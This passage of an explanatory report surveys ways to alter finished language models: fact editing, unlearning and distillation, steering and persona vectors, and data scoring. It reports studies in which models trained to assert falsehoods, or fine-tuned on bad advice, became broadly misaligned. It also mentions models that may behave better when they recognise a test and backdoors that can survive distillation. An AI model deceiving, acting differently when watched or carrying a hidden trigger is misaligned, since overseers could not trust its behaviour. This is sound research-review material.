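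The practical difference looks small for larger models. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found hardly any penalty for pretraining with one optimiser and fine-tuning with the other, in experiments that included existing models with up to 14 billion weights. But the paper measured performance and forgetting, and two models can score equally well while differing in disposition. Blank and colleagues' finding that plain gradient descent failed to pass on a teacher's hidden preference is more relevant, but it came from fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that the choice between Adam and Muon in pretraining changes how an assistant behaves.

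The evidence that the order of the text matters is better. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) trained models on text arranged from easy to difficult, by measures such as variety of vocabulary, then retrained them on the same text in random order. The ordered text gave better results. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered examples by their estimated influence on the model, which raised scores by up to 12.42 percentage points for one kind of model and 4.62 for another. These corpora were small, however. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three others and found that the models went through the same phases of learning in every case. Training was more stable with some orders than with others, and the gaps narrowed as models grew.

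None of these three experiments tested behaviour, but Tice and colleagues did. They found that documents about misaligned AIs helped or harmed the finished assistant depending on when in training they appeared, though the amounts also differed. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied the timing more systematically. Models began training with safe text only, and the safety measures started either immediately or after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. When the finished models generated text in the ordinary way, starting the measures after 20 to 60 per cent of pretraining often gave the safest results. When they used the search procedure from Safety Pretraining, starting immediately was best. A developer would therefore have to decide how the finished model will generate text before choosing when to introduce the safety measures.

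## Changing weights and activations after training

Adding markers, altering gradients and reordering the text all require a new training run. A developer can also change the weights and activations of a finished model, and Belrose and Pope's argument relies on this access. If developers could use it to correct whatever the model had learned from the corpus, the contents of the corpus would matter much less.

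### Rewriting one fact

ROME, a method Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published in 2022, changes a single fact a model has learned. For example, an experimenter could use it to make a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris answer "Rome" instead.

1. The experimenter first locates the fact. They run a sentence about the tower through the model, scramble the activations for the tower's name until the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations one place at a time. The places where this brings "Paris" back are probably where the model retrieves the fact. For many facts, they lie in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.
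2. The next step is to compute a change. A layer contains a table of weights $W$ that turns one list of numbers, the key $k$, into another, the value $Wk$. The key identifies the subject, and the value carries information about it. A search finds a new value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Rome".
3. The experimenter then writes the change into $W$.

In its simplest form, the third step is

$$W' = W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

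Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$, so the edit works for the tower. For another subject with key $k'$, the value changes by $(v^*-Wk)$ times $(k\cdot k')/(k\cdot k)$. The value doesn't change if $k'$ is at right angles to $k$, but if $k'$ is the key for another Paris landmark and the ratio is 0.3, that landmark's value changes by 30 per cent as much as the tower's. ROME uses statistics about the keys in ordinary text to reduce this interference, but it can't eliminate the interference because a network stores more subjects than the table has dimensions.

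The errors accumulate when a developer makes many edits in sequence. If each of a thousand edits moves an unrelated value by 1 per cent of its length in a random direction, the value ends up about $\sqrt{1000}\times1$ per cent, or 32 per cent, away from where it started. Edits that push in similar directions would move it further.

Developers can also update a fact by fine-tuning the model on text that states it, but this can have side effects on unrelated subjects. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, each to assert a false version of one of 12 facts. They used two styles of training data. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, then deleted the instruction. The second described a world in which the falsehood was true, along with its consequences.

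Every trained model asserted its false fact, but some also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. With the first style of data, misalignment was highest in models whose activations still marked the true version as true (correlations of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). The second style caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from training a model to say what it does not believe.

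They expect the same risk when developers update a model with correct information, because that information can also contradict what the model learned from its corpus. This is an inference, since they trained only on falsehoods and compared them with true statements the model already accepted. If they are right, a developer would do better to explain a change in the world to the model than to train it repeatedly on the new answer.

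### Suppressing a skill and removing it

Unlearning methods try to remove a whole subject or skill from a finished model. One of the simplest trains the model on the loss

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta),$$

which makes it better at predicting the text it should keep and worse at predicting the text it should forget. Other methods make its predictions on the unwanted text as uniform as possible, or push its activations on that text in a random direction.

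These methods can work with little data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) suppressed skills almost completely using labelled examples that amounted to less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data. But a little further training often restores what a model has unlearned, so the weights must still contain much of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make doing so sufficiently laborious.

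Lee and colleagues showed that a model's outputs can be misleading about what it has unlearned. They trained one model of 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until their outputs were nearly indistinguishable. No unlearning method that works on outputs could do better. Yet when they taught both models Korean, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

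A developer who tests only a model's outputs therefore can't tell whether it has lost a skill or merely stopped using it. The result also answers part of Belrose and Pope's case. Gradient descent matched the outputs almost perfectly, as the experimenters intended, but the training objective didn't reward removing knowledge that no longer affected those outputs.

#### Training a fresh model on the outputs

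Based on the third model, Lee and colleagues tried a remedy. They applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then trained a new one from random weights to copy its outputs. The new model learned the wanted skills and was much slower to relearn the unwanted one, in some cases nearly as slow as a model trained on perfectly filtered text. This fits the research on subliminal learning, in which hidden traits usually pass only between models that started from the same weights.

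Starting from random weights is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. The student starts from

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. At $\alpha=0$ the student is a copy of the unlearned model, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 almost nothing of that model is left. The student then learns to reproduce the undamaged model's outputs. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the removal last longer but required more computation for the repair.

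At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the corpus, so the saving is mostly in labelling. Few companies would use 60 per cent of a pretraining run's compute to remove one subject, but many already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and adding an unlearning step first would add little to their expenses.

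The method worked less well when Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, which Google had pretrained, using the WMDP questions on biology and computer security. The model resisted relearning better than after unlearning alone, but scored 4.88 per cent lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Other methods balanced relearning resistance and MMLU performance about as well. The team suspects it did too little repair, because it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the model's original training. Filtering remains more robust for developers who have not yet trained their model.

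### How to build a steering vector

Steering acts on the activations instead. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studied a common way of finding the direction to add. To steer sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the experimenter collects $N$ questions, each with a sycophantic answer and an opposite one. Let $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ be the activations in one layer for the two answers to question $i$. The steering vector is their average difference, and the experimenter adds a multiple of it to the activations $x$ at each step:

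$$v=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right),\qquad x'=x+\alpha v .$$

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the subtraction cancels most of what the activations encode about the question's topic. A positive $\alpha$ makes the model more sycophantic, and a negative one makes it less so.

Stronger steering changes the behaviour more but also damages the model's abilities. Raj measured this trade-off for seven behaviours, including refusal and hallucination, in four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For each behaviour, he looked for the strength that changed it most without lowering the score on any of three ability tests by more than a chosen limit. He then tested that strength on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, 37.5 per cent of the chosen strengths still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. The share rose to 72.7 per cent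 with a limit of 3 points and 76.8 per cent with 5.

Part of the poor result at 1 point may be statistical noise. Raj counted a setting as safe only if the whole margin of error was within the limit. If steering changed 3 per cent of the answers on a 1,500-question test, with no overall loss, the margin would already be about 0.9 points. But some settings that passed still harmed abilities outside the three tests, and changes measured on multiple-choice questions carried over unevenly to free writing. Developers who steer a model have to decide which abilities to protect, and may damage one they did not test.

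### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, made it easier to find such directions for character traits. The developer only has to describe the trait in words, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Software then generates answers with and without the trait, and the vector is again the difference between the average activations of the two sets.

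The directions that developers use to steer a model come from its pretraining corpus, and they form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found them in the open model OLMo-3 after 0.22 per cent of its pretraining, and those early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the model expressed a trait but did not erase the direction.

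#### Subtracting the trait in use

The obvious use of a persona vector is to subtract it while the model answers. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, 2026) did this for sycophancy and hallucination in three open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. At full strength, the rates of both traits fell from between 4 and 34 per cent to below 6 per cent in every model. The answers stayed coherent except when the team steered Llama 3.1 8B away from hallucination, which lowered its coherence score to 40 per cent.

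Subtraction can also remove what the developer wants to keep. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi taught 1,000 facts to Qwen2.5-7B about events after its training data ended. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6 to 93 per cent, but it became more likely to make things up. They expected this because a model can't distinguish a new fact from an invented one when it has seen neither. Subtracting the hallucination vector returned the rate of invented answers to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37 per cent and the model's general knowledge got worse.

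#### Adding the trait during training

Chen and Arditi got better results with preventative steering, in which they *added* the hallucination vector to the activations while the model learned the facts and left it out afterwards. Like the instruction in inoculation prompting, the vector leaves training with less to change. The rate at which the model made things up again returned to its original level, but accuracy on the new facts was 79 per cent, and MMLU scores held up. Preventative steering also did little harm to MMLU scores when the training data was clean.

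If this explanation is right, subtracting a bad trait's vector during training should make the trait worse. Drake and Eberstadt observed this in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misaligned persona, and broad misalignment rose from about 24 to 51 per cent. Steering with the same strength in a random direction lowered it. They did only one training run per condition, but the result suggests that a vector may not have the same effect in training as in use.

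Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering also changes traits it isn't meant to change. They fine-tuned their three models on data that brings out sycophancy or hallucination, with and without steering, then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

| Trait steered | Model | Trait after steering | Harmful answers, no steering | Harmful answers, with steering |
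|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

Without steering, training had pushed the traits to between 89 and 100 per cent, so steering only partly reversed them. Chen and Arditi had better results, possibly because they steered every layer instead of one and trained on true facts.

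Steering against hallucination reduced harmful answers far more than it reduced hallucination. The hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals, and the vector may mostly have prevented that. But when the team steered the larger Qwen model against sycophancy, its compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42 to 59 per cent. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths in each experiment, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single run.

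#### Scoring the training data

A persona vector can also help a developer decide which examples to train on. For a prompt $x$ with training answer $y$, let $y'$ be the answer the model would give by itself, and let $a$ stand for the activations. The score is

$$s=v\cdot\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big].$$

A high score means the training answer lies further in the direction of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should move the model toward the trait. Kowal and colleagues tested this score and a simpler one, $v\cdot a(x,y)$, which does not require the model to write its own answers. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the simpler score, 142 with the full score and 1,161 with ordinary influence functions.

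On a real set of conversations written by volunteers, the simpler score did best. Training a base model on the whole set raised its result on an instruction-following test from 38 to 67, and raised its score for "evil" answers only from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on just the 5 per cent of examples that scored safest by that measure gave the same 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

The scores were much less reliable when the data did not resemble the trait. Training on mathematics problems with mistakes in the solutions can also make a model more "evil", but the simpler score sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples in one such set. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a similar weakness when they scored their false-fact data on eight traits, including dishonesty and evil. Both styles of false data scored higher on dishonesty than true data by similar amounts, although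 one style caused more misalignment. An automatic safety filter did not help either, flagging at most 2.2 per cent of any false-fact dataset.

### Steering compared with asking

A developer can also change a finished model's behaviour by prompting it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma models and found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders was not competitive. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut this last finding. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, this kind of steering came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning result.

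*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows where steering falls behind. The paper sets each target at three levels of detail. The first might be to sound enthusiastic, the second to do so by celebrating, and the third to use the word "hooray". A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 4, for hitting the target, following the user's request and reading well, which Xu and colleagues then combined. The table averages their results for Gemma-2-9B over language, personality and sentiment.

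| Method | General aim | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Average-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on examples | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

Steering did as well as a prompt for a general aim, but for exact wording an average-difference vector was hardly better than no steering. This makes sense, because one direction added at every step can make a whole answer more cheerful but can't easily place one word in one spot. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) found that a prompt, by contrast, changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They trained a small model to imitate this by setting a separate steering strength for each token. It beat other steering methods and compared favourably with prompting on two of three benchmarks.

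Prompting also relies on the model to follow the instruction, a limit that these tests don't measure. A developer who worries that a model is hiding something has less reason to expect it to do so. Steering doesn't depend on the model following instructions, so researchers use it on models that might recognise a test and behave better than usual.

It is uncertain whether steering works as well on the largest models. Wu and colleagues, Xu and colleagues and Raj all used models with at most 9 billion weights. Wang and colleagues suppressed misalignment in copies of GPT-4o by subtracting their "toxic persona" direction, but GPT-4o is now an old model. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal forum post, reports that larger models had a narrower range of steering strengths that were strong enough to have an effect but not so strong that they broke the output. Its author steered models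 against well-known facts, and suspects that this does more damage than steering against a vaguer belief, such as a guess that a conversation is a test. No laboratory has published a systematic test of steering on a current flagship model.

### What the developer has to know first

Nearly all of these methods start from something the developer already wants to change.

| Method | What the developer must supply |
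|---|---|
| Editing | The fact and its replacement |
| Unlearning, with or without distillation | Examples of the unwanted subject or skill |
| Steering with contrasting examples | Pairs of answers with and without the behaviour |
| Persona vectors, in use or in training | A description of the trait |
| Scoring training data | Vectors for traits chosen beforehand |

Meeting these requirements takes much less work than labelling a whole corpus, which gives persona vectors an advantage over filtering when the problem is already known. A developer who learns that a model flatters its users can build a vector for flattery the same day. But someone fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names would have had to think of "19th-century views" as a trait before they could use a persona vector to detect it.

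Sparse autoencoders are a partial exception, because they produce a long list of features without anyone choosing them in advance. But to find the toxic persona feature in that list, Wang and colleagues still needed to know that the model had become misaligned, and they needed a copy of the model from before that happened.

Training a model on examples of good behaviour doesn't require diagnosing its internals either. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that this training reduced misalignment in a small Gemma model more than steering did, but a good deal of misalignment remained. As with unlearning, a model that gives better answers afterwards may still have the old behaviour in its weights.

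Training a fresh network to copy a model's outputs might also remove hidden behaviour that nobody has identified, as long as the behaviour never appears in the text used for copying. Lee and colleagues did not test this on backdoors. If the developer reused the original corpus, it would still contain the planted documents and their trigger, and the new network could learn the backdoor from the old model's outputs.
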